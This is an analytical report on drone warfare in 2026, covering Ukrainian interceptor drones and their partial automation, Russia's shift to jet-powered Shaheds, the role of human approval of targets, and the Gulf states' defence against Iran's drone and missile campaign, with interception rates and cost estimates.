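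Mykhailo Fedorov, then the defense minister, said that interceptors had destroyed more than 33,000 drones in March, but that total does not belong in this calculation. It includes Orlan and Zala reconnaissance drones and the small Molniya as well as Shaheds, as Levytska (2026) reports in *Interceptor drones destroyed record 33,000 Russian UAVs in March*. Russia launched only 6,463 long-range drones that month, so at least four-fifths of the 33,000 must have been other types. The total is also more than three times the estimated number of sorties, so the sortie figures probably leave out many of the crews who hunt small drones near the front.

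Fedorov also said the share of Shaheds shot down by interceptor drones had doubled in four months. Ukrinform's *Shahed drone interception rate doubled over past four months* reported this as a doubling of the overall interception rate, which is impossible for a rate already above 80%.

### Why more drones can get through at the same rate

The number of drones that get past a defense is

drones not stopped = drones launched × (1 − interception rate)

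So the number of drones getting through rises whenever launches grow faster than the share getting through falls. Welsch's monitor, which the Konrad Adenauer Foundation helps to publish, lists the following counts for the first four months of 2026. The March launch figure is calculated from the 2% increase he reports for April.

| Month | Launched | Interception rate | Not stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
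| January | 4,442 | 83% | 751 |
| February | 5,059 | 87% | 658 |
| March | about 6,450 | 90% | 671 |
| April | 6,583 | 89% | 722 |

Although the interception rate rose by three percentage points between February and March, slightly more drones got through because Russia launched 28% more. From March to April launches grew by 2%, but 51 more drones got through. If the interception rate had stayed exactly at March's level, the increase would have been about 13. The other 38 got through because the rate fell by just over half a percentage point.

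The number of targets hit grew even faster, rising 16% from 515 in March to 595 in April. Welsch does not explain why a larger share of the drones that got through hit a target, and one month's change may be due to chance.

By Anokhin's count, Ukraine stopped 84.4% of drones in April 2025, and 379 got through. A year later, it stopped a higher percentage, but nearly twice as many got through.

Even so, the biggest attacks did not overwhelm the defense. Ukraine claimed to have stopped 94.6% of the targets on 24 March, when Russia launched 948 drones in 24 hours. In February the rate varied between 72 and 94%, but it never fell below 89% on the four nights with around 400 drones. Russia had begun to stretch its attacks over a night and the following day. The March attack averaged about 40 drones an hour over the whole country, though, as in 2025, such totals can hide local bursts.

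### Software for the end of the chase

The P1-Sun can take over the last part of the pursuit. SkyFall trained its software on more than 10,000 videos of Shahed interceptions. Varenikova watched a test in which a pilot manually flew the interceptor toward a dummy Shahed. The software detected the dummy well before the pilot could have seen it and marked it with a green square. The pilot flew closer until the outline was clear, ordered the software to follow it and let go of the controls. When the interceptor was close enough, the pilot pressed a button to attack.

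This shortens the search and reduces the skill needed for the final approach, but the pilot still flies most of the way and decides whether to follow the target and whether to strike it. Between November 2025 and June 2026, SkyFall's interceptors made dozens of AI-assisted strikes, out of thousands of interceptions in total. If "dozens" means fewer than 100 and "thousands" means at least 2,000, the software helped with less than 5% of the interceptions.

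Merops, an interceptor from a company founded by former Google chief Eric Schmidt, also homes in on its target by itself. DroneXL (2026) reports a 95% hit rate once the pilot has brought it within sight of the target, so the figure excludes flights in which the pilot never finds the Shahed.

Terminal guidance may matter most when the radio link fails. Defence24 reports that jamming and other electronic warfare cause most interceptor losses, and that developers want software that can finish the attack after the link breaks. A person would still choose the target but could not call off the attack once the link was lost.

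### One operator and two buttons

A system from MaXon Systems, a Kyiv start-up, automates much more of the flight. Fedorov announced it on 8 June 2026, and DroneXL gives the same date for the system's first confirmed combat interceptions, in the Kharkiv region. The interceptions may have happened earlier, because UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian AI Interceptors Are Now Downing Russian Shahed Drones Autonomously* dates Brave1's report of the combat trials to 22 May.

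The operator presses one button to launch the interceptor, a small winged drone that costs about $3,500. It climbs to a set height and waits. The operator selects a Shahed on the radar picture and presses a second button. An autopilot then flies the interceptor toward the Shahed, using radio beacons and onboard sensors instead of satellite signals. Near the target, software from an unnamed Dutch company finds the Shahed on camera and steers the interceptor into it. The operator can cancel at any moment, according to UNITED24 Media.

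| Step | Piloted interceptor | P1-Sun with AI guidance | MaXon system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target | Situation center and crew | Pilot | Operator, on the radar display |
| Flying toward it | Pilot | Pilot | Software |
| Finding it on camera | Pilot and navigator | Software, then pilot | Software |
| Final approach | Pilot | Software | Software |
| Order to attack | Pilot, close to the target | Pilot, close to the target | Operator, before the pursuit |

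As the last row shows, a P1-Sun pilot has seen the target's outline before giving the final order, whereas MaXon's operator approves a radar track and software does the visual identification afterward. At a pursuit speed of 250 km/h, the interceptor needs about seven minutes to fly the 30 km to the edge of its working area, so several minutes can pass between approval and impact. The operator's power to cancel is a safeguard only if someone is watching the camera picture or learns in some other way that the track was wrong.

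The interceptor is also slow. It pursues at 200 to 250 km/h, which is 15 to 65 km/h faster than a Shahed cruising at 185 km/h. Starting 2 km behind, it would need eight minutes to catch up at the lower speed and just under two at the higher one. It can reach 300 km/h in short bursts. It can also stay airborne for 70 minutes, so it can wait near the expected route and try a second target after a miss.

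Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, in *Next-generation interceptors*, describes the system as automating 95% of the full interception cycle, from launch to destruction. That figure is the share of the process that is automated, not the success rate. If software did 19 of the 20 steps in an interception and the remaining step were choosing the target, every interception would still need a person. DroneXL reports that the Kharkiv test logged "90 to 95 percent autonomous interceptions", with pilots making minor corrections. This could mean that most interceptions needed no correction or that software performed most of each interception. Ukraine also has a separate goal of stopping 95% of all aerial targets.

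The system also does not yet let one person fight many drones at once. Varenikova writes that further automation could eventually let a pilot supervise several missions, rather than one at a time as in mid-2026. MaXon's chief executive, Oleksiy Solntsev, described one operator controlling several distant launch stations as a research goal. The capacity model's gain from about one slow drone per pilot to 24 per approver was therefore still a plan. The immediate benefit is that operators do not need months of flying practice.

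### How widely Ukraine uses it

In June 2026, MaXon was preparing to fill its first order from a military unit. The official registration that precedes state purchases was still under way, and Solntsev claimed only several confirmed kills. The ministry said it was scaling up the technology but did not publish how many systems or crews there were. Defence24's analysis, written after July, repeats the June description and adds no results. Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi do not mention the system in their October review of the year's air war. The evidence to late 2026 therefore indicates that the weapon works and has destroyed several Shaheds, but does not show that it contributed noticeably to the national interception rate.

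MaXon's June model was too slow to catch jet-powered Shaheds, which would have limited its contribution anyway. Ukraine stopped only 66% of the jet-powered drones in October 2026, compared with 89% of conventional Shaheds, according to UA.News' *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026).

No public account describes a Ukrainian interceptor drone that picks its own target. SkyFall says it is testing interceptors that would launch automatically when radar detects an attack, but a drone can take off and wait while a person decides where to send it. Human control is less certain for Sky Sentinel, a prototype automatic gun turret. Euromaidan Press cites reports that the turret has already shot down Shaheds but doesn't explain whether a person approves each target.

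### Relief for pilots, or a step toward removing approval

MaXon's stated aim is to shift interception from "pilot workload to software execution", according to Tech.eu's *MaXon Systems secures funding to build autonomous air defence* (2026). On this view, automation solves the pilot shortage without changing who chooses the target. The evidence for the shortage is strong because it comes from the air force and the course that Bower and Martire attended, as well as from companies with a commercial interest. Ukraine can get most of the benefit by automating the flying and having a person choose the target, since flying takes minutes and choosing takes seconds.

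Another interpretation is that each step makes the next one easier. Once software flies the drone, identifies the Shahed and steers into it, the human only has to click on a radar track, and software could do that too. Varenikova writes that the requirement for human confirmation is now more an ethical limit than a technical one. If one operator eventually controls dozens of interceptors at several sites, a burst of drones could arrive faster than that person can select targets. The commander would then have to add operators, approve targets in groups or let the software choose.

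Some Ukrainian leaders share the worry. President Volodymyr Zelensky told the United Nations that it was only a matter of time before drones attacked people on their own. Robert Brovdi, who commands the Unmanned Systems Forces, warned that uncontrolled development of AI could make people lose control of weapons, according to Censor.NET's *Ukraine is already successfully intercepting ’Shahed’ drones*. During the test that Varenikova attended, SkyFall's software also locked onto a team member playing a Russian soldier and waited for the pilot's order.

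Bower and Martire doubt that the technology is as close as this suggests. In April 2026 they called push-button interception "economically and operationally divorced from reality", because it needs excellent radars, expensive cameras and computers, and AI models that work in bad conditions. MaXon's $3,500 price two months later weakens the economic objection, although that price does not include the radar. A few kills in one region are not enough evidence to overcome the operational objection.

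Removing human approval is also technically harder than automating flight. Recognizing a Shahed from behind, after a person has pointed the interceptor at it, is a narrow task. Choosing which radar track to attack requires ruling out friendly aircraft, and Varenikova reports that telling friend from enemy remains a major challenge. Bower and Martire also found that interceptor crews have difficulty identifying friendly forces, especially where several teams' areas overlap.

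## Jet-powered drones over Ukraine since summer 2026

Ukraine's interceptor drones succeeded against Shaheds because they were faster. In the summer of 2026 Russia removed that advantage by switching much of its production to jet-powered drones, which fly two to three times as fast as the old ones. Their speed also leaves defenders less time to detect and identify a target and decide whether to fire. Russia launched fewer drones overall during the change, so the results from July onward help separate the effect of speed from that of numbers.

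### From an experiment to most of the launches

Russia's use of piston-engined drones peaked in May 2026, when it launched 8,100 long-range drones, according to *How the battle for Ukraine's skies changed in 2026* (2026). Russia was still experimenting with jets then, launching 10 to 12 a day according to Ukrainska Pravda's *The jet threat* (2026). *A war of drones* counts about 350 jets in June and 1,500 in July. In UA.News' *Ukraine shoots down up to 85% of Russia's jet-powered drones*, Ukrainian air force spokesman Yurii Ihnat gives figures of 2,800 for August and more than 3,500 for September. UNN's *Ukrainian interceptors are already shooting down more than half of jet-powered "Shaheds"* (2026) gives a lower September figure of 2,730, which probably covers only part of the month.

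By August, Ukrainian military intelligence believed Russia was building about 3,000 jet-powered drones a month and fewer of the piston-engined Geran-2. Jet-powered drones cost more and are harder to build. Kyle Glen told The Kyiv Independent that this was why total launches had fallen to under 5,000 in July.

An overnight bombardment on 20 August killed 15 people in Kyiv, and drones that kept arriving through the day killed two more. At the end of the month, Russia launched about 800 jet-powered drones in four days. In the week of 22–28 November, jet-powered drones made up 1,126 of just over 1,900 launches, or 59%.

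Jet-powered drones seldom arrive in large groups, however. Ukraine's defense ministry says Russia sends several at a time toward different regions (UA.News, *Jet-powered drones traveling at 400 km/h*, 2026). In mid-October Ihnat estimated about 100 by day and another 100 by night, an average of one every seven minutes over the whole country. In the capacity model, one person can approve ten targets flying at 400 km/h, so a group of several would not create a queue, but it is harder to say whether a person has time to decide on even one.

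### How fast the jets fly

Published speeds range from about 400 to 1,000 km/h because they describe different models in different phases of flight. The table combines figures from Kravchenko's *The Russians have been launching new "Geran-4" jet drones over Ukraine* (Ukrainska Pravda, 2026), Digi24's *Serviciile secrete ucrainene dezvăluie datele tehnice ale Geran-5* and NV's *Russian Geran-5 drone operates like miniature cruise missile* (2026). The last column gives the time to cross the 18 km used in the capacity model.

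| Drone and phase of flight | Speed | Time to cover 18 km |
|---|---|---|
| Piston-engined Geran-2, cruising | about 185 km/h | 350 s |
| Geran-3, top speed | 370 km/h | 175 s |
| Geran-4, maneuvering | 300–400 km/h | 162–216 s |
| Geran-4, top speed | 500 km/h | 130 s |
| Original Geran-5, cruising | 450–600 km/h | 108–144 s |
| New Geran-5 (K5-K), cruising | over 450 km/h | under 144 s |
| New Geran-5 (K5-K), final dive | up to 1,000 km/h | the dive is shorter than this |

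The defense ministry's figure of about 400 km/h fits a Geran-4 on its way to the target. Moskalenko (2026) writes in *Russia's faster Shaheds could rival ballistic missiles this winter* that the jets cross defended zones at more than 800 km/h. None of these models cruises that fast, and only the new Geran-5 is known to exceed that speed, in a dive. A 45-degree dive from its 6 km ceiling would last about 30 seconds at a constant 1,000 km/h. Moskalenko also expects interceptors flying at 450 km/h to catch the jets when they turn or slow down to save fuel, which the interceptors could not do if the jets kept flying at 800 km/h.

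Jet engines burn a lot of fuel at full speed. Danylo Shynhelskyi of the Come Back Alive foundation told Ukrainska Pravda that on long flights the jet-powered drones slow to the speed of ordinary Shaheds, and interceptor drones can then catch them. Russia therefore often uses them against cities within a few hundred kilometers of the launch site, so they can fly fast for most of the route.

Altman (2026), in *Russia's Jet-Powered Shahed Drones Are Quickly Evolving*, writes that both altitude and speed protect the Geran-4 against cheap interceptors. The drone can climb to 5,000 m, twice the height a 23 mm cannon can reach.

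### How the mix lowers the interception rate

Ukraine's General Staff reported stopping 871 of the 1,126 jets launched in the week of 22–28 November, or 77.4%, and 91% of the other drones. The total rate depends on how many of each kind Russia sends:

total rate = (jet share × jet rate) + (other share × other rate)

(0.59 × 77.4%) + (0.41 × 91%) = 83%

In May, jets made up about 5% of launches. With that mix and the same two success rates, Ukraine would have stopped 90%. The change in mix alone therefore lowers the overall success rate by seven percentage points. Of the roughly 1,910 drones in the November week, about 325 got past the defense, compared with about 185 if the mix had been the same as in May.

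Meanwhile, Ukraine got much better at stopping jet-powered drones. In the table, the July and August rates are Ihnat's estimates. The September rate is the defense ministry's count of 1,935 jet-powered drones brought down, divided by Ihnat's figure of 3,500 launched.

| Period | Jets launched | Share stopped | Jets not stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | 1,500 | about 40% | about 900 |
| August | 2,800 | about 60% | about 1,120 |
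| September | 3,500 | 55% | about 1,570 |
| October | not available | 66% | not available |
| 22–28 November | 1,126 in a week | 77.4% | 255 in a week |

At the November pace, nearly 1,100 jet-powered drones a month would get past the defense, more than in July, even though the interception rate had almost doubled. Ihnat says even five to ten hits per hundred drones can have serious consequences.

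The newest counts are lower. Ukraine stopped only 55 of 93 jet-powered drones on the night to 29 November, and drones hit 27 locations (UA.News, *On the night of November 29, air defense forces shot down*, 2026). It stopped 34 of 52 on the night to 2 December (UNN, *Russia attacked Ukraine with 77 drones, most of them jet-powered*, 2026), 29 of 36 the next night (UA.News, *Russia attacked Ukraine with strike drones; air defense forces destroyed 76 targets*, 2026) and 39 of 51 on the night to 4 December (UNN, *Russia attacked Ukraine with 71 drones*, 2026).

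Over these four nights together, Ukraine stopped 157 of 232 jet-powered drones, or 68%. The air force published each count while drones were still flying, including up to ten on each of the mornings of 2 and 4 December. If all 20 were jets and Ukraine stopped every one, the rate would be 76%. The improvement may therefore have paused, but four nights are too few to show that it has reversed.

### Fighters, missiles and faster interceptors

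The most direct way to counter a fast drone is to use a faster weapon. UA.News' *Ukraine's Air Defense Forces Shoot Down 60–80% of Russian Jet Drones* reports that F-16s, Mirages and MiG-29s play a key role. Yurii Cherevashenko, the air force's deputy commander, called the F-16 one of the most effective means against jet drones, but said Ukraine was using up the aircraft's service life extremely quickly, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Air Force deputy commander*. Denmark has supplied 50,000 rounds for the F-16s' guns, according to a headline in UNN's *The Defence Intelligence of Ukraine revealed the specifications of a new modification* (2026). That is enough to load an F-16 about 100 times. Using the gun saves missiles, but the pilot has to get close to the drone.

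Surface-to-air missiles are also fast enough. Oleksii Kolesnyk, who runs the Ukrainian firm Reactive Drones, says in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones* (2026) that to conventional air defenses a jet drone is another target, much like a cruise missile. But the missiles are in short supply. Firing one PAC-3 at each of September's 3,500 jet drones would have used up nearly six years of production at the 2025 rate. Ihnat said in October that crews were gaining experience but the number of weapons was not growing, and that doing better would take more missiles and ammunition.

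That leaves interceptor drones, which are cheap but have to chase their targets. A squadron commander with the call sign Ramzes describes the problem in Defence Blog's *Ukraine's drone hunters can't keep up with Russia's fastest drones* (2026). If a jet flies at 300 km/h and the interceptor at 310, an interceptor starting 2 km behind would need 12 minutes and 62 km to catch up, and its battery would run out first. His crews' kills in June depended on luck and on catching a jet as it slowed to maneuver.

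Defence Blog's rule is that an interceptor should be at least 25% faster than its target. Against a jet drone flying at 400 km/h, that means 500 km/h, which would close a 2 km gap in 72 seconds. Cherevashenko told a parliamentary commission on 6 October that 20 manufacturers were working on such interceptors and three had promising results, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukrainian Air Force works with 20 interceptor UAV manufacturers*. The ones he described fly at 460 to 500 km/h, which solves the problem of flight speed, but an operator on the ground still steers them by live video and has to react faster than before.

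It is too early to credit these interceptors with most of the improvement. After a test in September, President Zelensky said that one had hit a jet-powered drone but that its controls needed more work, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine has 'successfully tested' new interceptor against Russian jet-powered drones, Zelensky says*. Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine intercepting more Russian Geran-4 jet-powered drones, General Staff says* reports that some of the new interceptors had shot down dozens of jet-powered drones by late October. But Ukraine was stopping well over a thousand a month, and Cherevashenko did not expect enough of the interceptors to be delivered before the end of November. Defence24's *Ukrainians found a way to deal with Russian jet-powered drones* (2026) says reorganized interceptor units probably caused the improvement, but notes that Ukraine has not explained it. Fighters,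 guns and missiles are a more plausible explanation.

### Earlier warning and better positions

A defense can also gain time by detecting the jets sooner. In late November Ukraine's air force first showed its Swedish-supplied Saab 340, a radar plane that can track aircraft and missiles 300 to 400 km away, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Sends Hundreds of Drones and Missiles at Ukraine a Day*. A jet at 400 km/h takes 45 minutes to fly 300 km. Sweden's ground-based Giraffe radars reach up to 100 km, which gives up to 15 minutes of warning, and the smaller RADA radars reach 10 to 35 km, which gives about one and a half to five minutes. Warning times may be shorter for small or low-flying drones, and Ukraine's radar coverage still has gaps.

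Earlier detection gives everyone in the chain extra minutes, including the person who approves the shot. A 15-second approval takes up a sixth of the available time if the drone is first detected at 10 km and under 2% if at 100 km.

Good positioning gives crews more warning and helps them deal with the speed of jet-powered drones, since they can wait where the drones usually turn or slow down. Shynhelskyi wants fully equipped units along the whole front to engage drones on the way in, because missile batteries that far forward risk being hit. The Nemesis brigade already launches interceptors from uncrewed boats in the Black Sea.

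An interceptor that approaches a jet-powered drone head-on doesn't have to be faster than the drone, but its pilot has to react much more quickly. If the interceptor flies at 300 km/h toward a drone flying at 400 km/h, they close the last 2 km in about ten seconds. The faster interceptor, chasing from behind, takes 72 seconds to close the same distance.

Ukraine has also attacked the launch sites, where the jets' speed does not matter. Cherevashenko called this the best option but said that concrete protects the sites well.

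### What software takes over

Automated guidance helps most in the last seconds of an interception. Zoria (2026) reports in *A hobby computer, a cheap airframe, and a Russian jet drone* that software on the Zirka interceptor detects the target, tracks it and steers toward it, while the crew mostly manages the closing speed. The software replaces the pilot's aim and reflexes, but someone still has to send the interceptor after a particular drone.

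More than a dozen robotic gun turrets near Kyiv use computer vision to aim at jet drones on their final approach, according to NV's *How Ukrainian AI-guided robotic turrets down Russian jet drones with shrapnel clouds* (2026). The 208th Anti-Aircraft Missile Brigade says its ground robot shot down a jet drone on 23 November, according to Katola's *Ground robot joins Ukraine's hunt for Russia's jet Shaheds* (2026). A person may still decide when such a "robot" fires, because an operator can control a gun remotely, and a turret that aims itself can wait for an order.

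Fog and cloud also limit the software. Ramzes says that nearly all Shaheds can get through in such weather, and that even interceptors with automatic guidance cannot reliably find them. Crews told Moskalenko that Russia times launches of its slower drones for these conditions.

### Whether speed rules out human approval

Colonel Oleksandr Saienko, a former brigade commander, argues in Euromaidan Press that at 500 to 700 km/h a delay of several dozen seconds may make interception impossible. A drone at 600 km/h covers 5 km in 30 seconds. He expects operators to get less and less time "until automation becomes a requirement". The automation he describes consists of radars that detect sooner and command systems that classify targets by themselves, so a defense could have both and still leave the decision to fire to a person.

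Oleksiy Honcharuk, a former prime minister who chairs the Nemesis brigade's expert council, goes further and imagines walls of interceptors that launch when radar detects an attack, with no pilots involved, according to DroneXL's *Ukraine is scaling up interceptor drones* (2026). Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026) presents the MaXon interceptor as a way around the human reaction time that limits conventional air defense. But that interceptor is too slow to catch a jet at full speed, so its quick reactions would be of little use against one.

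The strongest evidence for the claim comes from Katola (2026). *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production* reports that faster drones can cut the reaction time of a mobile fire group's gun crew from about a minute to as little as six seconds. Higher speed in level flight would not account for this by itself, because a crew that has a minute against a drone at 185 km/h has 22 seconds against one at 500 km/h. But a jet-powered drone diving at 1,000 km/h covers the last 2 km in seven seconds. Volunteers in Kaza and colleagues' experiment needed 9 to 15 seconds to classify one object, so a crew facing such a dive could not identify the drone, ask for permission and still fire in time.

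For the rest of the defense, however, human approval does not appear to have been the main constraint since July. Ukraine went from stopping about 40% of jet-powered drones to stopping 77%, even as the drones got faster, and it relied heavily on piloted fighters. Officials blamed the remaining failures on a lack of missiles, weather and slow interceptors, and did not mention waiting for approval. One engineer on an interceptor program told The Kyiv Independent that the jet-powered drones were an engineering problem with an engineering solution.

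This evidence has gaps. Ukraine may have shortened its approval procedures without announcing it, which would mean that the old procedures had prevented some interceptions. Some of the improvement may also come from Russia's choice of targets, because NV mentions tests of jets against western Ukraine, and the drones would have to slow down on such long flights. Still, nothing public suggests that Ukraine let software choose the targets, and defense against jets could not have improved this much if human approval had made it impossible.

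A gun crew with six seconds to respond can still act on a human decision if its commander has cleared it in advance to fire at anything that dives into its zone. Ukrainian fighters are now hunting the same drones, so the safety of that clearance depends on the arrangements for keeping friendly aircraft out of the zone.

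## Iran's drone campaign against the Gulf states in 2026

Ukraine had four years to build a drone defense using cheap weapons and many people. The Arab states of the Gulf had instead spent tens of billions of dollars on missile defense, as Roberts (2026) notes in *Fences Not F-35s*. When Iran began firing at them on 28 February 2026, they had good interceptors for ballistic missiles but few weapons cheap enough to use against large numbers of drones. Some also had little distance in which to intercept drones, since Kuwait City, for example, is less than 90 km from Iran.

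### The opening wave

American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and several senior commanders. Iran retaliated mainly against the Gulf states, several of which host American forces. CSIS used the defenders' reports to count 867 drones and 339 missiles on 1 March, then 190 to 392 weapons a day through 8 March.

The drop was probably less sudden than it appears from these figures. Iran had started firing on 28 February, and early government bulletins gave running totals, so the count for 1 March probably covers two days. That would make the opening wave about 600 weapons a day. Asianet Newsable's *GCC Defenses Blaze as 2,000+ Iranian Missiles, 1500 Drones Shot Down* (2026) describes a similar decline. The Gulf states reported about 2,150 interceptions by the morning of 6 March, nearly three-quarters of them in the first 72 hours, or about 540 a day at first and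 165 a day afterward.

At its peak, Iran's campaign was no heavier than a large Russian attack. According to Park, in *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, Russia has routinely launched 700 weapons a day, a level Iran reached for perhaps two or three days.

In the week CSIS studied, Iran fired 1,422 drones and 246 missiles at the United Arab Emirates, or 55% of all the weapons and 66% of the drones. Drones made up about 85% of the weapons aimed at the UAE and Saudi Arabia, about half of those aimed at Kuwait and a third of those aimed at Qatar, where the United States has its Al Udeid air base. In Saudi Arabia, nearly 70% of the weapons that defenders reported shooting down in the first three weeks were heading for oil facilities or the oil-rich Eastern Province.

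The UAE showed reporters wreckage from the Shahed-136, the Shahed-107 and the jet-powered Shahed-238. According to CSIS, markings on other debris suggest it came from a Russian-built Geran-2 with jam-resistant navigation. If so, Russia was sending improved versions of the Shahed back to Iran.

### How many drones the UAE stopped

By 7 March the UAE had detected 1,184 drones and intercepted 1,110 of them (94%), according to Harding in *Iran's 'fire and revenge' attacks falter against Gulf air defences*. Subtracting each running total from the next shows how the interception rate changed. The other totals come from Hit 96.7's *UAE air defences detect 137 missiles, 209 drones*, Al Jundi's *Ministry of Defence*, The Media Line's *UAE Tallies 189 Ballistic Missiles and 941 Drones Since Iran’s Retaliation Began* and the Emirati newspaper Aletihad.

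| Drones newly reported | Detected | Intercepted | Fell in the UAE | Share intercepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the first count | 209 | 195 | 14 | 93.3% |
| By about 2 March | 480 | 450 | 30 | 93.8% |
| By 4 March | 252 | 231 | 21 | 91.7% |
| By 7 March | 243 | 234 | 9 | 96.3% |
| By 9 March | 256 | 249 | 7 | 97.3% |

The share of drones getting through fell from about 8% to 3% after 4 March. Smaller attacks do not fully explain the improvement, because the number of drones detected was almost the same in each of the last three periods. Crews may have learned from the first days, and foreign help was arriving.

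The UAE's figures list every detected drone as either intercepted or fallen inside the country. They include no separate count of drones that crashed into the sea, although the ministry gives one for missiles. A drone that "fell" may have landed in empty desert.

After 9 March the UAE published only one running total, which Park describes as a count of detections. Janes calls the 1,977 drones counted by 31 March "engaged", while GDN Online describes a later total of 2,191 as intercepted. If Park is right, these figures are not enough to calculate an interception rate for the rest of the campaign.

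Other Gulf states did worse against drones. By 6 March Qatar had stopped 97% of missiles but only 72% of drones, and Bahrain 86% of missiles but only 71% of drones, according to Asianet Newsable. In Ukraine, by contrast, drones are much easier to stop than ballistic missiles. The difference probably reflects the air defences Qatar and Bahrain had bought, since a Patriot battery is little help in finding a small drone flying low over the sea.

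The largest published total of interceptions comes from the secretary-general of the Gulf Cooperation Council. He said on 10 June that its six members had intercepted more than 7,000 ballistic missiles and drones, but he did not say how many had got through (Gulf Times, *Gulf states have intercepted over 7,000 Iranian missiles, drones*, 2026).

### What got through

Some of the most costly attacks involved only one or two drones, too few to saturate air defenses. *War Comes to the Gulf* (Dent, Eisenstadt and colleagues, 2026) describes single drones or pairs striking Saudi Arabia's Ras Tanura refinery and Qatar's industrial cities of Mesaieed and Ras Laffan in the first three days. QatarEnergy, one of the world's largest gas exporters, then halted production as a precaution.

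Drones kept getting through as the attacks shrank. Around 11 March two fell near Dubai's international airport and injured four people, and others hit fuel tanks at the Omani port of Salalah, according to Zawya's *Iranian attacks on Gulf civilian infrastructure continue*. Around the start of June a Shahed struck a terminal at Kuwait's international airport, killing one person and injuring 63, according to Semafor's *Kuwait arms up against Iranian drones*.

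Debris from successful interceptions also did harm, and Dent and colleagues thought it had caused much of the damage in the first three days. By early April, the UAE had reported 13 deaths, including two members of its armed forces, and 217 injuries. These figures include victims of missiles and debris as well as drones.

The damage to American bases is harder to establish. CSIS cites reports that the opening barrage hit parts of the US Navy's headquarters in Bahrain, and Roberts writes that Iranian weapons struck radars worth a billion dollars. *‘Red Status. Possible incoming’* (Harding, 2026) reports that the attacks killed six American personnel and six civilians in Kuwait. Iran said in November that it had destroyed an American early-warning radar in Bahrain, but the US military said it had shot down both drones Iran launched.

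### Aircraft for drones, Patriots for missiles

The defenders generally kept their Patriots for ballistic and cruise missiles. Park lists helicopters, airplanes and short-range ground weapons as the Gulf states' main defenses against drones. American forces also had two interceptors built to destroy drones, the Coyote and the Roadrunner, as well as laser-guided rockets like those the US Air Force fitted to its F-15Es after April 2024.

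Harding describes the defenses as rings, with fighters farthest out, long-range interceptors behind them, and machine guns and jammers close in. The UAE's defense ministry said some of the noise residents heard came from fighters engaging drones and cruise missiles. British Typhoons and F-35s also shot down drones, and Britain sent Kuwait a Rapid Sentry air-defense system.

Using aircraft saved Patriot missiles, but it tied up pilots who had other work. Qatari Typhoons also had to stop two Iranian Su-24 bombers, which they shot down with long-range missiles. Gulf News' *Winning the drone war requires a new playbook* adds that fighters and helicopters often have to deal with drones because ground radars detect them so late.

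Francis Tusa, a military analyst quoted in The National's *One minute to impact* (2026), says that defenders in Kuwait may have as little as 45 seconds to respond to some attacks. Late detection also explains why they have so little time. A Shahed flying at 180 km/h takes half an hour to cover 90 km and covers only about 2 km in 45 seconds, so if a crew has 45 seconds to stop one, it has already flown nearly all the way unnoticed. A better sensor could add many minutes to the response time, far more than the 15 seconds gained by removing a 15-second approval.

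### Who gave permission to fire

The best direct evidence comes from a Kuwaiti air-defense officer, who told Harding that during the first attacks crews received permission to fire "in seconds". This suggests that someone outside the crew still authorized the shots, or at least allowed the crew to fire for a period. The public account does not show whether one permission covered one target or many.

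American Patriot crews work in a similar way. A warrant officer at Kuwait's Ali Al Salem air base says his crew can launch within seconds of getting "the okay to react", according to an article published before the war by CENTCOM, the American military command for the Middle East. An older article from the command's air force, AFCENT, describes a control truck where three people assess each track and may have only 30 seconds to decide whether to engage.

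The people in a Patriot battery's control truck can be quite junior. When Iran fired missiles at Al Udeid in June 2025, American Patriots defended the base. TWZ's *Largest Patriot Salvo in U.S. Military History* quotes General Dan Caine, the top American officer, asking reporters to imagine being the 25- or 26-year-old first lieutenant who directed the fight. Caine described where the lieutenant sat but did not say which launches needed permission from above.

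The National credits Kuwait with shooting down 97 missiles and 283 drones. This figure probably covers only the first days, since Kuwait had reported well over 400 interceptions by 6 March. At 15 seconds each, one person could have approved all 380 shots in 95 minutes. Bursts would have been harder to handle, but the published counts don't show when the weapons arrived. If many drones arrived at once and each shot had to be approved within 45 seconds, one person could approve only three.

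Authority was divided among nations and among forces within them. Kuwait's army and its National Guard reported separate drone kills on the same day. Dent and colleagues credit real-time intelligence sharing and years of joint training with helping the Gulf states and the United States detect attacks early. But sharing warnings does not determine which force fires, and it did not prevent Kuwaiti forces from shooting down three American F-15Es.

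The claims also overlap. On 13 November, Bahrain said it had intercepted two drones, and the US military said its forces had shot down two launched toward Bahrain, according to Khaleej Times' *Iran renews strikes on Bahrain after 2 months* (2026). These were almost certainly the same two drones. Park suspects that the Gulf states' high totals in March also included American kills. If so, the public figures cannot show which country's officers made most of the decisions.

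None of these accounts describes a Gulf battery choosing its own targets, though this remains possible because a Patriot can engage automatically. The officers who described their work did not complain about waiting for permission.

### What the defense cost

The defenders published counts of what they shot down but not what they fired, so any estimate of the cost depends on unit prices. The table uses the UAE's totals to early April, CSIS's price for a Shahed, Gulf News' price for a Patriot, and prices from the earlier cases for air-to-air missiles and interceptor drones.

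| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2,191 Iranian drones | $20,000–$50,000 each | $44–110 million |
| Stopping all of them with air-to-air missiles | One missile per drone, $500,000–$1 million each | $1.1–2.2 billion |
| Stopping all of them with interceptor drones | $3,330–$8,400 per drone stopped | $7–18 million |
| Firing Patriots at 507 ballistic missiles | One or two per missile, $3–4 million each | $1.5–4.1 billion |

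The UAE probably spent less on stopping drones than the air-to-air figure, because helicopters, guns and jammers stopped some of them. But the table leaves out misses, flying hours, crews and damage. Gulf News writes that an hour of F-16 flight costs far more than the drone the jet is hunting, but it assumes a Shahed costs only a few thousand dollars, well below CSIS's lowest estimate.

Ballistic missiles were expensive to stop even if every Patriot interceptor hit. The UAE also has THAAD, an American system that intercepts missiles at higher altitudes and costs about $12 million per shot. Firing one THAAD interceptor at each of the 507 missiles would have cost about $6.1 billion. The table omits what Iran paid for those missiles, so it can't be used to calculate a cost-exchange ratio for the whole campaign.

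The supply of interceptors was a more urgent problem than their cost. Within three days, the UAE and Qatar had asked the United States for more. If the UAE's crews fired two Patriots at each of the 507 missiles, they used 1,014, or about 20 months of American PAC-3 production at the 2025 rate. Park notes that any resupply during the war would have to come from American stocks, and Roberts cites an assessment that the United States and Israel would refill their own stocks first.

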